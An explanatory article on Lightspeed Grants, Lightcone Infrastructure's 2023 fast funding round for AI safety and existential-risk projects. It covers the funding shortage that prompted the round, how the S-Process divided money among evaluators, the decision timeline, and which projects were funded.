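# Lightspeed Grants: Lightcone Infrastructure's 2023 fast grant round

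## Slow grants in early 2023 and what Lightspeed promised

Lightspeed Grants was a funding round for projects on AI safety and other existential risks, meaning risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, announced the round on 7 June 2023 with $5 million to give away. Lightcone promoted the round as fast, in a field where applicants sometimes waited months for an answer. It offered a form that would take one to two hours to fill in and a decision within 60 days, or within 14 days for applicants who could not wait that long.

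### The organisations and people

LessWrong is a forum for writing about human reasoning and about risks from AI. Lightcone also ran a workspace, the Lightcone offices. Open Philanthropy was a foundation and, in 2023, the main source of money for work on existential risk. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists two grants to Lightcone, worth $4.5 million over two years. Lightcone was short of money that summer. On 14 June, a week after launching Lightspeed, it appealed for its own funding on LessWrong.

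Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, wrote the launch announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023). In it he said he had more than five years of grantmaking experience with two existing programmes, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so much of his criticism was of a system he had helped to run.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made grants to individuals and small teams, mostly for AI safety. It belonged to EA Funds, a set of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good. The LTFF started in 2017. In 2023 it took applications year-round, and its managers had other jobs. Habryka was still one of them when he launched Lightspeed. The managers have since decided to shut the fund, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF*.

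The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who was also Lightspeed's primary funder. Ian David Moss pointed out on LessWrong that the two programmes shared a main funder and apparently a method for dividing the money, and asked how they differed apart from turnaround time. Habryka answered that Lightspeed was "a kind of spinoff of the SFF". He also wanted it to create some competition between ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other funders. None of the Lightspeed evaluators served in the SFF round before or after it, so he thought it was worth applying to both.

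### Why money was short and answers slow

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, shut down. The Future Fund had given out about $100 million in six months, according to *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, the launch post of a grant programme that began with about $2 million. Applicants now had fewer places to ask for funding.

Applications to the LTFF averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund's managers raised their bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Under the new bar, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. Even so, the fund was spending around $1 million a month in the spring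 of 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870.53 in reserve, roughly enough for one month's grants. Of the grants that cleared the bar, the managers put about the weakest 40% on hold until they could raise more money.

*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) explains why the fund was short of money, as two of the people running it saw the situation in late August. They attributed low donations to the FTX crash, the funding gaps it left at other organisations and a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had also stopped guaranteeing the LTFF a fixed sum and would instead add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF wanted to spend $6.2 million over the next six months and expected to receive $2.1 million. In the same appeal, Habryka said he thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best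 grants he had seen as a grantmaker, many of them to young researchers who could not wait. By 13 September, new donations and matching had brought in about $3.3 million and the worst of the shortage was over, but the shortage had lasted throughout the period when Lightspeed was taking and judging applications.

Answers were slow for a partly separate reason. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days, close to the four weeks it advertised as typical and well within its stated maximum of eight. But in the comments under the payout report, one person wrote that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the following four months and heard nothing. Someone from the fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Another commenter had just spoken to an applicant who hadn't known about the hold and now suspected that their application was caught in it. Applicants couldn't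 tell whether the fund had missed their emails, was still evaluating their application, or wanted to approve it but didn't yet have the money.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, thought the fund's structure could not handle its workload. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes people fitting grantmaking around their main jobs, with no manager to hold them to their hours or deadlines. Bergal also took a good share of the blame personally. The move to rolling applications had made the problem worse, because someone had to track a separate deadline for each application and the work required steadier hours than part-time fund managers could give.

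### Habryka's diagnosis

Habryka complained that applicants had to fill out needlessly complicated forms and could then wait months, often without any updates.

He blamed part of the delay on "donor chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether another will fund a project first. Suppose a research group needs $100,000 and two donors both think it deserves the money. Each would rather the other paid, since that leaves $100,000 for something else, so both wait and the group goes months without funds. Donors who do not talk to each other can also both pay, or each can assume the other has already paid and leave the project with nothing. Hiring more staff to read applications does not solve these problems, because they come from poor coordination between funders. Lightspeed tried to solve them with the S-Process, in which several evaluators state their preferences and software combines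 them into one set of grants.

Habryka thought uncertainty itself did harm, mostly to small experiments. Applicants wait as long for a small grant as for a large one. A team might want $10,000 for a two-month trial and, if the trial goes well, a larger grant to continue. If each application takes three months, the team spends six months waiting and two months working before the real project can start. Habryka's own example was the gap between finding that a beta test had gone well and being able to move forward with the project. Delays like this give people good reason to skip the trial and ask for the large grant straight away, or to drop the idea.

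Habryka claimed only that the wait *can* last months, which is consistent with the LTFF's 29-day median. Most LTFF applicants did not wait that long, but the risk is enough to do the damage he described, because someone deciding whether to give notice at a job or renew a lease has to plan for a long wait.

### The case to funders

Habryka made a separate argument to potential donors. He thought a donor who cared about existential risk had three options. They could fund friends and acquaintances directly, which limited them to the opportunities close to them. They could set up something like a foundation. Or they could give the money to a fund such as the LTFF, which meant giving up control over it and seeing little of what it paid for, especially since the LTFF was publishing fewer explanations of its grants.

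The LTFF's publication record supports Habryka's last point. Its payout report for 2022 and early 2023 contains figures from July 2023, so it came out after Lightspeed's launch. The previous report dated from December 2021, so donors had gone about a year and a half without one when Habryka made his announcement in June.

Lightspeed would let funders read the applications, use evaluators Lightcone had selected or bring their own, and pay organisations directly. Funders could change the amount they gave after seeing the evaluations, or withdraw. Habryka expected a good number of new donors because interest in the risks of AI had risen sharply that spring. He promised to reply within 24 hours to any funder who wrote in. A LessWrong commenter thought centralised fundraising could bring in at least $10 million. Habryka asked for introductions and added that there would very likely be more good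 applications than money to fund them.

### The offer of 7 June 2023

| Term | What Lightcone offered |
|---|---|
| Budget | $5 million, and "(probably) more in future rounds" |
| Size of request | $5,000 to $5 million |
| Time needed to apply | 1-2 hours |
| Deadline | 6 July 2023, anywhere on Earth |
| Ordinary answer | 30 to 60 days, around the start of August (by 6 August, according to the grant website) |
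| Faster answer, if requested | 14 days from submission |
| Aim for later rounds | most answers within two weeks |

The 60 days ran from the launch, so applicants might wait one to two months, depending on when they applied. Evaluators had about a month after the deadline to judge the applications. The 14-day answer came from a different group, who could immediately make what Lightcone called venture grants from budgets they already held. Habryka asked people to request it only if a quick reply would help them substantially, because the group's capacity was limited. He said he wanted to answer most people within two weeks but had settled for something "somewhat less ambitious while we find our footing".

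Five million dollars was about five months of LTFF spending, so for applicants this was a substantial new source of money, though a small one beside the Future Fund. Habryka named four areas where he thought a project was most likely to change humanity's long-run course:

- reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI
- preventing the development or spread of new biological pathogens
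- improving the reasoning of key global decision-makers
- uncovering "crucial considerations", meaning ideas that could shift our understanding of the future

Projects outside these areas could apply too, and he expected to fund several of them.

Habryka listed seven past grants from the LTFF and SFF that he thought especially good, as a guide to his taste. Daniel Filan had received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. The SERI MATS programme had received $316,000 to pair promising newcomers with experienced researchers for eight weeks. The Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, a group of scientists developing a COVID vaccine that people could give themselves, had received $13,000, the smallest grant on the list. The largest was $524,000, which suggests that Habryka had in mind projects much smaller than $5 million, although one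 applicant could in principle ask for the entire amount.

Individuals, nonprofits and projects without charitable status could all apply. Habryka told people who asked that the round could probably fund a PhD or pay someone a salary, as long as the person did enough for the public benefit to satisfy the US tax authorities.

### Filling in the form

The main question on the form began, "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" Applicants then had to give the project's goal, how they would know if they had reached it, and how the work would lead to the impact. Elizabeth (2023), who had applied to both funds, noticed in *Grant applications and grand narratives* that the LTFF used an identical question. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ulrik Horn thanked Habryka for making the two forms so compatible. Anyone who had already written an LTFF application could reuse much of it, which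 must have helped many people finish within two hours.

Elizabeth still disliked the question. Her projects were narrow, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans to see whether they had a problem, and the words "on the world" made them feel "small and sad". She felt an urge to claim more impact and certainty than she believed in. Other questions on the Lightspeed form asked how a project might expand. In her application to review the research on stimulants, she found she had added a testing protocol she didn't want to develop, and she removed it before submitting. The grantmaker calebp, who had worked on the LTFF's form, replied that most applicants seemed to treat the question as a plain request for the project's expected consequences, and that their answers did not read like grand narratives. That is some evidence, but it comes only from people who finished the form, and calebp thought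 it possible, though unlikely, that the question was putting others off. Elizabeth did like that Lightspeed's evaluators had said they would come back with any questions. She could state the result a project would lead to and stop there, whereas on other forms she felt she had to cover every objection in advance.

Applicants needed to give only a very rough breakdown of their budget. The sample on the form was 45% for six months' salary, 35% for payroll insurance and tax, 10% for a contractor and 10% for software and other expenses. Applicants could give a range or several scenarios. Individuals who would live on the grant had to ask for the full cost of employing themselves, including self-employment tax.

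Habryka thought that people spent too long on applications mainly because they were nervous or put them off. Lightcone therefore held a video call every Thursday from noon to 2 p.m. Pacific time, where applicants could fill in the form together and ask questions. The last call fell on deadline day. *Final Lightspeed Grants coworking/office hours before the application deadline*, the reminder posted for it, gives the example of an applicant who needs $10,000 to learn technical AI alignment. As in June, Lightspeed promised such an applicant an answer within 14 days if requested, and otherwise around the beginning of August.

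Applicants could edit their applications after submitting them and track their progress. This mattered because many had also applied elsewhere. Habryka told one person who was still waiting on the LTFF, with little hope, to apply to Lightspeed too and cancel one application if the other succeeded. People who won money from another fund were to update or withdraw their Lightspeed application. The editing ran through Airtable, an online database service, where applicants with access could see who else had access. This exposed the names of other people seeking money, so Lightcone had each applicant request access and wait for someone to approve it. One applicant who was stuck waiting to make last-minute changes asked whether this was a bug.

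Lightcone's staff and collaborators, the evaluators and the funders could read every application. The venture evaluators could also read an application if the applicant had asked for a fast answer. Any of the main parties might publish the evaluations. The form had a field for confidential information, which would not be published, but the evaluators and funders would still see it.

Successful applicants who lacked charitable status needed a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a grant on someone else's behalf. Habryka named Hack Club Bank for this and guessed that it would also handle money from other donors, for a fee. Granted AI's *Exploratory Grants in AI Safety*, a listing on a grant search site, preserves a draft of the grant website with EA Funds in that role, so the arrangement seems to have changed at some point. The application form also had a checkbox about China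 and India, where grants were hard to pay out. A commenter asked about Russia, where many banks had been cut off from the SWIFT payment network and Western banks might refuse a transfer. Habryka thought Russia would be slightly easier but still quite hard, and said he might add it to the checkbox.

### Doubts about the two hours and the dates

A commenter on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* on LessWrong disputed both of the main promises. The commenter wrote that working out how a grant would be taxed would take more than one or two hours, and asked whether people who did not know their tax position should find out first or just apply. Habryka said to apply anyway. He thought most applicants would have a rough idea of their tax situation, but agreed that it could be tricky, and that the form would then take some people longer than he had advertised. So the estimate was fair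 for someone with a clear project and simple finances, and even more so for someone with an old LTFF application to copy from. But the round was also meant for first-time applicants who planned to live on the grant and had never been self-employed, and for them the estimate was too low.

The commenter also doubted the dates. According to the comment, effective altruism organisations did not seem to keep their promises about response times. They said they would get back to people and then did not, and they seemed willing to accept the effect on applicants' mental health. The commenter asked why anyone should expect Lightspeed to be different.

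Habryka called this "a pretty fair criticism". He was "quite confident" that applicants would get answers around the start of August, because the evaluation process more or less depended on that date. He also thought that people who asked for a reply within 14 days would get one, but he was much less sure what the reply would be, and warned that meeting that deadline might mean rejecting many of them.

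## How evaluators were chosen and how the money was divided

### The evaluators

Lightcone worked with the funders to choose about five people to judge the full round, the slower track in which evaluators assessed all the applications together. Habryka wrote in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that Lightcone looked for general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants or their references. He did not mention expertise in a particular field, such as biosecurity or machine learning.

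Habryka later wrote that Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each, a total of $100,000, or 2% of the advertised budget. The LTFF had struggled with managers who fitted grantmaking around other jobs, and paying evaluators to work for about a month was one way to avoid that. Lightspeed received about 600 requests, so an evaluator who looked at every one in the month after the deadline would have had to review around 20 a day, for roughly $33 per request.

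Lightcone does not seem to have published the evaluators' names. Habryka gave none when he launched the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed Lightspeed's grants beside its own, but identified only its own evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. The fund names recommenders who agree to be named. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists six, including the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz.

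It is also unclear whether Habryka was one of the five. He did assess applications, though possibly only as the organiser. He began one comment with "When I evaluated these grants" under *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a LessWrong post asking grantmakers to be more open about how much money they had. For the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Lightcone launched in July 2026, he named seven evaluators, including himself. Anonymity may have spared the 2023 evaluators some lobbying, but applicants could not tell whether a friend or a rival was judging them.

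That matters more when the organisers choose evaluators partly for whom they know. The benefit of choosing them this way was that it could save a lot of time over hundreds of applications. For example, Austin Chen, who applied on behalf of the grant programme Manifund, gave Linchuan Zhang, one of the LTFF's managers, as his reference. An evaluator who already knew Zhang could message him and perhaps get a frank answer that day, without first having to introduce themselves and then decide how far to trust his opinion.

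People whose references no evaluator knew were at a disadvantage. Their applications took longer to check, and an evaluator short of time could easily put them aside in favour of a project that a friend had vouched for. Chen's own application was for money to give budgets to "unusual/offbeat individuals", some with no connection to effective altruism, so he evidently thought that existing funders were missing good people outside their circles. In SFF rounds, recommenders declared conflicts of interest at the start and could not fund groups where they had one. Habryka described no such rule for Lightspeed in the launch post. A rule like that deals with close ties and would do little about the much more diffuse advantage of having a well-known reference.

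### Where the S-Process came from

Lightspeed divided its money using the S-Process, a method it took from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF is a "virtual fund", meaning it organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who established SFF with Tallinn's support, co-developed the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation", because funders and recommenders can simulate what would happen if the funders delegated their money differently.

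In late 2019 the participants did this in a spreadsheet, according to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. Habryka worked on the method with SFF for years. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a recorded conversation with Chen, he said he had "historically built the S-Process" and was generally very proud of it. By 2023 the spreadsheet had become an app, and Habryka said he had already made many changes that applicants would not see to adapt it for Lightspeed.

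### How evaluators stated their preferences

For each project, an evaluator used a graphical tool to draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the project already had. Evaluators did not vote on applications or score them out of ten. One participant in an SFF round remembered setting two points for each project, the value of the first dollar and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing. Participants could also bend the line between the points. Only relative values mattered, so an evaluator who doubled all their numbers would change nothing.

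Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to a podcast at 10 and thinks the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $20,000. They value the first dollar to a research lab at 8, falling steadily to zero at $80,000. The podcast gets the first $4,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 8. After that, the evaluator funds both, keeping the value of the next dollar equal. With a budget of $28,000, they would give $8,000 to the podcast and $20,000 to the lab, and another dollar to either would be worth 6. The lab gets more money, even though its first dollar is worth less, because the value of further dollars falls more slowly for the lab than for the podcast.

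With a full set of curves, the software can work out the order in which an evaluator would spend a budget of any size. This is useful because each funder decides how much money each evaluator should distribute.

### Sharing the cost

In Habryka's description, the software then went through four steps:

1. It worked out what each evaluator would fund if they were the only one taking part.
2. Where several evaluators had paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, it split the cost and refunded the rest. If four evaluators each gave an organisation $1,000, each got back $750.
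3. Each evaluator's refund went to whatever they would fund next, regardless of what the others were doing.
4. It repeated the process until the refunds were zero or very small.

Two hypothetical evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each. Ana would fund project P up to $60,000, then Q up to $60,000, and put anything left into R. Ben would also fund P up to $60,000, then S up to $50,000, then R.

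On the first pass, Ana and Ben each give P $60,000. Ana puts her remaining $40,000 into Q, and Ben puts his into S. P now has $120,000 in pledges, but both evaluators wanted it to have $60,000, so the software refunds $30,000 to each. Ana spends $20,000 of her refund to finish funding Q and puts the other $10,000 into R. Ben spends $10,000 of his to finish funding S and puts the other $20,000 into R.

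Now they overlap on the first $10,000 of R, so each gets $5,000 back. Both put it into R again, which produces refunds of $2,500 each, then $1,250, and so on. When the refunds run out, the bill looks like this:

| Project | Ana pays | Ben pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Q | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| S | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| R | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
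| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If Ana and Ben had given separately, without talking, P would have received $120,000, twice what either thought it should have. Q and S would have received $40,000 each and R nothing. If each had assumed that the other would pay for P, then P, both donors' first choice, would have received nothing, and R, their last, would have received $90,000. P would also have been left waiting if they had played donor chicken.

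### Who gains from this way of dividing money

Q got its full $60,000 although Ben never wanted to fund it. The result would have been the same if he had thought it was a waste of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Grants made through the S-Process therefore don't represent the group's average opinion.

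This changes the problem with networks but doesn't solve it. An unknown applicant has to win over only one evaluator with enough budget left to fund the project, whereas a vote would require several. But a well-connected applicant also needs only one, and an evaluator who overrates a friend's project can fund it without persuading anyone else. Outsiders would also get little help if the evaluators all knew the same researchers.

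An evaluator could still gain by hiding what they want. Suppose Ana leaves P off her list because she expects Ben to fund it. Ben pays the full $60,000 for P and has only $40,000 left for S. Ana funds Q and puts $40,000 into R. Compared with listing P, this moves $10,000 from S, which she didn't choose, to R, which she did. The refunds make this less tempting, since hiding her interest in P saves her $30,000 instead of the $60,000 it would save without them. It is also risky, because P gets nothing if Ben does the same.

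Habryka said the method would maximise the preferences of funders and evaluators using "a number of somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions". He didn't list them, but one is presumably that the value of a project does not depend on which others get money. If two groups apply to build the same tool, an evaluator may want to fund either one but not both, and a separate curve for each group can't represent that. Habryka said they had settled on this algorithm after trying many variations.

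SFF used a different variation in its own round in the second half of 2023. Its recommenders took turns allocating money, each putting the next portion wherever they valued it most. With equal turns, Ana and Ben would make the same four grants but could split the cost differently. If Ben wanted to complete S before giving anything to P, Ana would have paid for most of P by the time he reached it, and she would end up paying $55,000 and Ben $5,000. With refunds, they would still pay $30,000 each, because the software splits the cost based on whether both wanted to fund P, regardless of who reached it first. Refunds therefore protect evaluators from paying more than their share for a project just because they were the most enthusiastic about it.

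### What funders could change

According to Granted AI's copy of the grant website, the aim was to let funders coordinate while keeping "maximum freedom for each funder". Funders could still change their budgets or withdraw after reading the evaluations.

The software could recalculate the grants whenever a budget changed. If a funder read Ben's reasoning, lost confidence in him and cut his budget to $60,000, P and Q would still get $60,000 each, while S would fall to $30,000 and R to $10,000. If Ben lost his whole budget, P would still get $60,000, all of it from Ana. Q would get $40,000, and S and R would get nothing. Projects near the top of several lists were fairly safe, but a project with a single supporter could lose all its funding if a funder changed their mind about that evaluator.

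Letting donors join without promising anything probably made it easier to recruit new ones. Applicants faced uncertainty, though, because nobody knew how much money was available until the funders made their final decisions.

In SFF's process, funders could also ignore the result. Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before SFF's round had finished, and that grant stood even though the S-Process later recommended $223,000.

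### Running alongside SFF

Lightspeed and SFF ran their 2023 processes at the same time and drew similar applicants. Splitting costs within each round could not stop the two rounds from paying twice for the same project, so the organisers fixed Lightspeed's amounts first and fed them into SFF's calculation. For example, FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $472,577 from Lightspeed, and SFF's recommenders could take that into account before they added $404,000.

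Since the rounds shared no evaluators and SFF had six recommenders, an organisation that applied to both might win funding by convincing just one of about eleven people. Keeping the panels separate also let Tallinn compare how they evaluated much the same field. Habryka expected the programmes to differ more in later rounds, once Lightcone controlled the whole process.

### Venture grants

For the venture grants in its first round, Lightspeed used grantors from SFF's existing speculation grants programme, who could each approve grants from a preset budget without consulting a committee. Lightspeed let them spend their balances on its applicants too. Habryka said this was quicker than starting from scratch and that Lightspeed would have its own grantors later.

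The grantors were volunteers, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* reports that at one point about 20 grantors had around $10 million between them, up from $4 million at the start. Critch and Habryka designed the programme together.

One person with the power to spend money immediately may spend it badly, so Lightspeed planned to review venture grants after they were made. The full round would evaluate every venture grant, and Lightcone would raise or lower the grantor's budget according to how much good it thought the grant had done.

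The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, shows how this works in SFF's own rounds. Alice, an imaginary grantor, has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving $150,000. In the next round, the recommenders judge how much good that $50,000 did compared with the most valuable dollar Tallinn gave in the round. Suppose they decide it did as much good as $33,000 spent that well. Tallinn also chooses how much to put back into the programme as a whole. If he puts back three times the total value of the grants, Alice gets three times $33,000, or $99,000, and her budget rises to $249,000.

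At that rate, Alice breaks even if the recommenders value her grant at about $16,700, and her budget shrinks if they value it at less. If Tallinn put back only one dollar for each dollar of value, even a perfect grant would only restore her budget to $200,000. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF excludes her opinions when it values her grant.

The scheme rewards grantors for anticipating what the recommenders will like, so it pushes the fast money towards the same projects as the slow money. A grantor like Alice can still back a project she expects the recommenders to dislike, but she will have less to give next time.

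For applicants, a speculation grant works like an advance, because SFF subtracts it from whatever the round later recommends. A group that has received $50,000 gets another $70,000 if the round recommends $120,000. If the round recommends $30,000, the group gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. SFF warns, however, that a poor evaluation can hurt the reputations of both the group and the grantor.

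The same thing happened with some Lightspeed applicants. Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, had a speculation grant of $275,000. Lightspeed's evaluators recommended $76,000, so the venue kept the $275,000 and got nothing extra.

Habryka suggested the fast track for people who weren't sure they would go ahead with a project, because withdrawing after the software had divided the money among everyone was "a logistical headache". He advised people with several ideas to enter one in the full round and use the fast track for the others, which they might switch to if they got the money.

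The promised 14-day answer depended on volunteer grantors in a programme run by SFF. SFF says a speculation grant can come as soon as a week after the request, but it sets no deadline for a decision. Lightcone could not make a grantor approve a request within two weeks, so if none had, it could only tell the applicant that.

### Could the S-Process be fast?

One of Habryka's colleagues on the LessWrong team supported the project but thought "lightspeed" should mean about 24 hours, and proposed calling it "Quite Fast Grants".

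JJ Hepburn, a founder of the charity AI Safety Support, made a more serious objection on the Effective Altruism Forum after the round. He liked Lightspeed overall and wanted it to return, but thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast. As far as he knew, nobody had ever run it quickly. The software can't divide the money until it has every parameter, so a small problem can delay the whole round.

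Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-Process. Both included venture or speculation grants, which he called by far the fastest way he knew to decide on grants. He said they had worked well for several years.

Habryka was right that an applicant could get money quickly, but this was because individuals could bypass the joint calculation. Hepburn's point still holds for the other applicants, who all have to wait if one evaluator is a week late or a funder is still deciding on a budget.

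One advantage of the full round over the LTFF's rolling applications was that everyone in a joint round works towards a single date, and a delay is obvious to all of them. That makes the S-Process better suited to giving applicants a date they can plan around than a quick answer.

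## What applicants experienced and what was funded

### How much people asked for

Lightcone received about 600 requests for its $5 million. The requests totaled about $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and about $350 million at their maximums. Habryka gave these figures in reply to *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a post from 7 August 2023. The average default request was therefore about $250,000.

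Habryka had found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the bar he had used in earlier SFF rounds and at the LTFF. He guessed he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. The advertised budget would cover a quarter to a third of what he had already found.

A LessWrong commenter used a model to estimate that high-quality requests totalled only $2 million to $3 million, which would have left some money unspent. But the model's full range was $25,000 to $25 million, which includes Habryka's figure. Habryka's estimate deserves much more weight because he had assessed the actual applications, although it is still one person's judgement.

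People in the field had heard about the funding shortage before the decisions came out. Thirteen days after the deadline, the researcher John Wentworth posted *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023), in which he passed on word that Lightspeed had far more promising applications than it could fund. He suggested that applicants ask for less, which Lightspeed applicants could still do because they could edit their requests until the evaluations ended.

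Other funders also received many applications. The Nonlinear Network, another new grant round, got about 500, mostly from people who had not applied to other effective altruism funders. Manifund had received 60 requests in a month and had already committed a third of its budget.

Lightcone gave applicants the same figures for demand in its rejection emails. The $5 million would cover about 3% of the money requested, which one rejected applicant mistook for the share of applications Lightspeed could fund. The list of grants includes 95 projects, or roughly one request in six.

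### From the deadline to the decisions

More than 200 applicants, about a third of the total, had asked Lightcone to consider them for both a fast venture grant and the full round. Lightcone emailed all of them on 29 July, and one of them later posted the email under *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Lightcone told them that the time for venture grants was over and that any grant would now come through the full round, which would finish in two to three weeks. Its best guess was that it would make a final decision on 14 August and send the money by the end of the month.

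| Date in 2023 | Event | Days after launch | Days after deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Launch | 0 | |
| 6 July | Deadline | 29 | 0 |
| 20 July | Last 14-day answers due | 43 | 14 |
| 29 July | Email ending venture grants | 52 | 23 |
| 6 August | Final decisions due, according to the website | 60 | 31 |
| 8 August | Email that bounced for one applicant | 62 | 33 |
| 14 August | Final decisions expected, as of 29 July | 68 | 39 |
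| 31 August | Payments expected by this date | 85 | 56 |

Lightcone's application form implied a later response date than its website did. Chen's published application shows that the form asked applicants whether they needed a response faster than mid-August. An answer on 14 August would therefore be on time according to the form, though eight days later than the website had promised.

The applicant who posted the July email had proposed monitoring wastewater in places without a central sewer system, such as Nigeria. Several months later they had still heard nothing. They assumed that Lightcone had rejected the proposal, but wondered whether the silence was an oversight. Habryka checked and found that an email to the applicant on 8 August had bounced. He apologised and promised to send the contents privately.

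Habryka did not say publicly what the email contained. He was replying to someone who wanted to know whether they had a grant, so it presumably contained the decision. If so, Lightcone answered at least some applicants two days after the promised 60 days, and six days earlier than it had predicted in July.

One bounced email out of hundreds is a small failure, but it left this person with the uncertainty Habryka had set out to reduce. Applicants had a link for checking their application's status, and Habryka had acknowledged in the same thread that Lightcone should make it easier to find.

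### Was the round late?

Hepburn remembered decisions taking "much longer than expected" but still arriving fairly quickly overall. He thought Lightcone had handled the delay really well, and certainly much better than the LTFF had handled its own. He judged grantmakers more by how late they were than by how long they took, because it is the uncertainty that hurts applicants.

In *Uncommon career advice*, he urged grantmakers in general to set a hard due date and to put good communication ahead of a quick decision. If he were applying again, he would also set his own date and withdraw the day after a grantmaker missed it. A Lightspeed applicant who followed this rule and held Lightcone to 6 August would have withdrawn on 7 August, one day before Lightcone sent the email that bounced.

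Habryka disagreed that the round had been very late. He said Lightcone had kept to its timelines "or only mildly extended them". As he remembered it, everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and the round's decisions went out at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later, after a small problem.

For the full round, the dates support Habryka, because a delay of two or even eight days is hardly much longer than expected. Hepburn was writing from memory and may have been thinking of people who were offered grants only after Lightcone found more money, or of people waiting for payment.

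Habryka's account of the fast track is harder to reconcile with the July email. Even someone who applied on the last day should have had an answer within 14 days, by 20 July. But on 29 July Lightcone told more than 200 people that venture grants were over, and anyone among them who had applied on launch day had waited 52 days for that email. They may all have received an earlier message that no grantor had chosen their project so far, but the posted text of the July email does not mention one. Applicants who wanted only a venture grant, and were not in the full round, may also have had quicker answers.

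Settling this would require Lightcone's records of when it received and answered each application. Payment records would also help. Successful applicants do not seem to have written publicly about when their money arrived, so it is unclear whether Lightcone paid them by the end of August.

The round's name made any delay look worse. Hepburn thought it was never a good idea to name something after the feature that everyone else in the market is failing at, giving OpenAI as an example, because the name creates high expectations that are hard to escape. Under the launch post, Habryka's colleague had proposed "Quite Fast Grants", and someone also suggested "Lightweight Grants". "Lightweight" would have suited the round better than "Lightspeed", because the application form was short and Lightcone could keep it short without depending on volunteers, evaluators and funders to finish on time.

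### Where the money went

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, almost twice what Lightcone had advertised, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023. This was slightly more than the $9.16 million recommended in SFF's own round. Habryka later gave Lightspeed's total as around $10 million.

Four recipients, including Wytham Abbey, already had speculation grants that covered some or all of what Lightspeed recommended for them. These grants accounted for about $451,000 of the $9.62 million, and the other recommendations came to about $9.17 million.

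The 95 grants ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, with a median of $54,900. The ten largest made up 37% of the total:

| Recipient or project | Work | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Theoretical AI alignment research | $493,000 |
| FAR AI | AI safety research | $472,577 |
| Schnabel AI Safety Litigation | Legal action on AI safety | $404,200 |
| Palisade Research | Research on dangerous AI capabilities | $401,627 |
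| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | Research and policy on existential risk | $339,900 |
| Campos Safer AI Project | AI risk management | $325,800 |
| Legal Priorities Project | Legal research on existential risk | $302,900 |
| SERI MATS | Training for alignment researchers | $297,818 |
| MATS London | Training for alignment researchers | $282,300 |
| Apollo Research | Testing AI models for deception | $277,169 |

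Applicants could ask for up to $5 million, but none got even a tenth of that. SERI MATS got no new money from its recommendation because it already had a speculation grant of $885,000.

Well over half of the grants were for work on AI, much of it research by individuals. Seven grants, ranging from $1,000 to $88,900, went to projects with "interpretability" (the study of what happens inside AI models) in their names. The round also funded activism. PauseAI and two other projects campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development got $138,900 between them, and the Campaign for Responsible AI got $250,000.

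Biosecurity was one of Habryka's four priority areas, but few of the grants were specifically for it. Lantern Bioworks got $72,000 and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $32,930. Some of the broader organisations that received grants also worked on pandemics. Tallinn was also funding biosecurity through SFF's round, giving SecureDNA another $803,000 and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, $548,000.

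Some of the other grants were well outside the usual range of AI safety funding, including $30,000 for a study of war strategy, $16,800 for work on the replication crisis in science and $59,200 to hire an assistant for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Elizabeth had worried that the form pushed her to inflate her narrow projects, but the evaluators did not need a grand narrative to fund them. She got $60,000 for the one on vegan nutrition and $22,500 for the one on stimulants.

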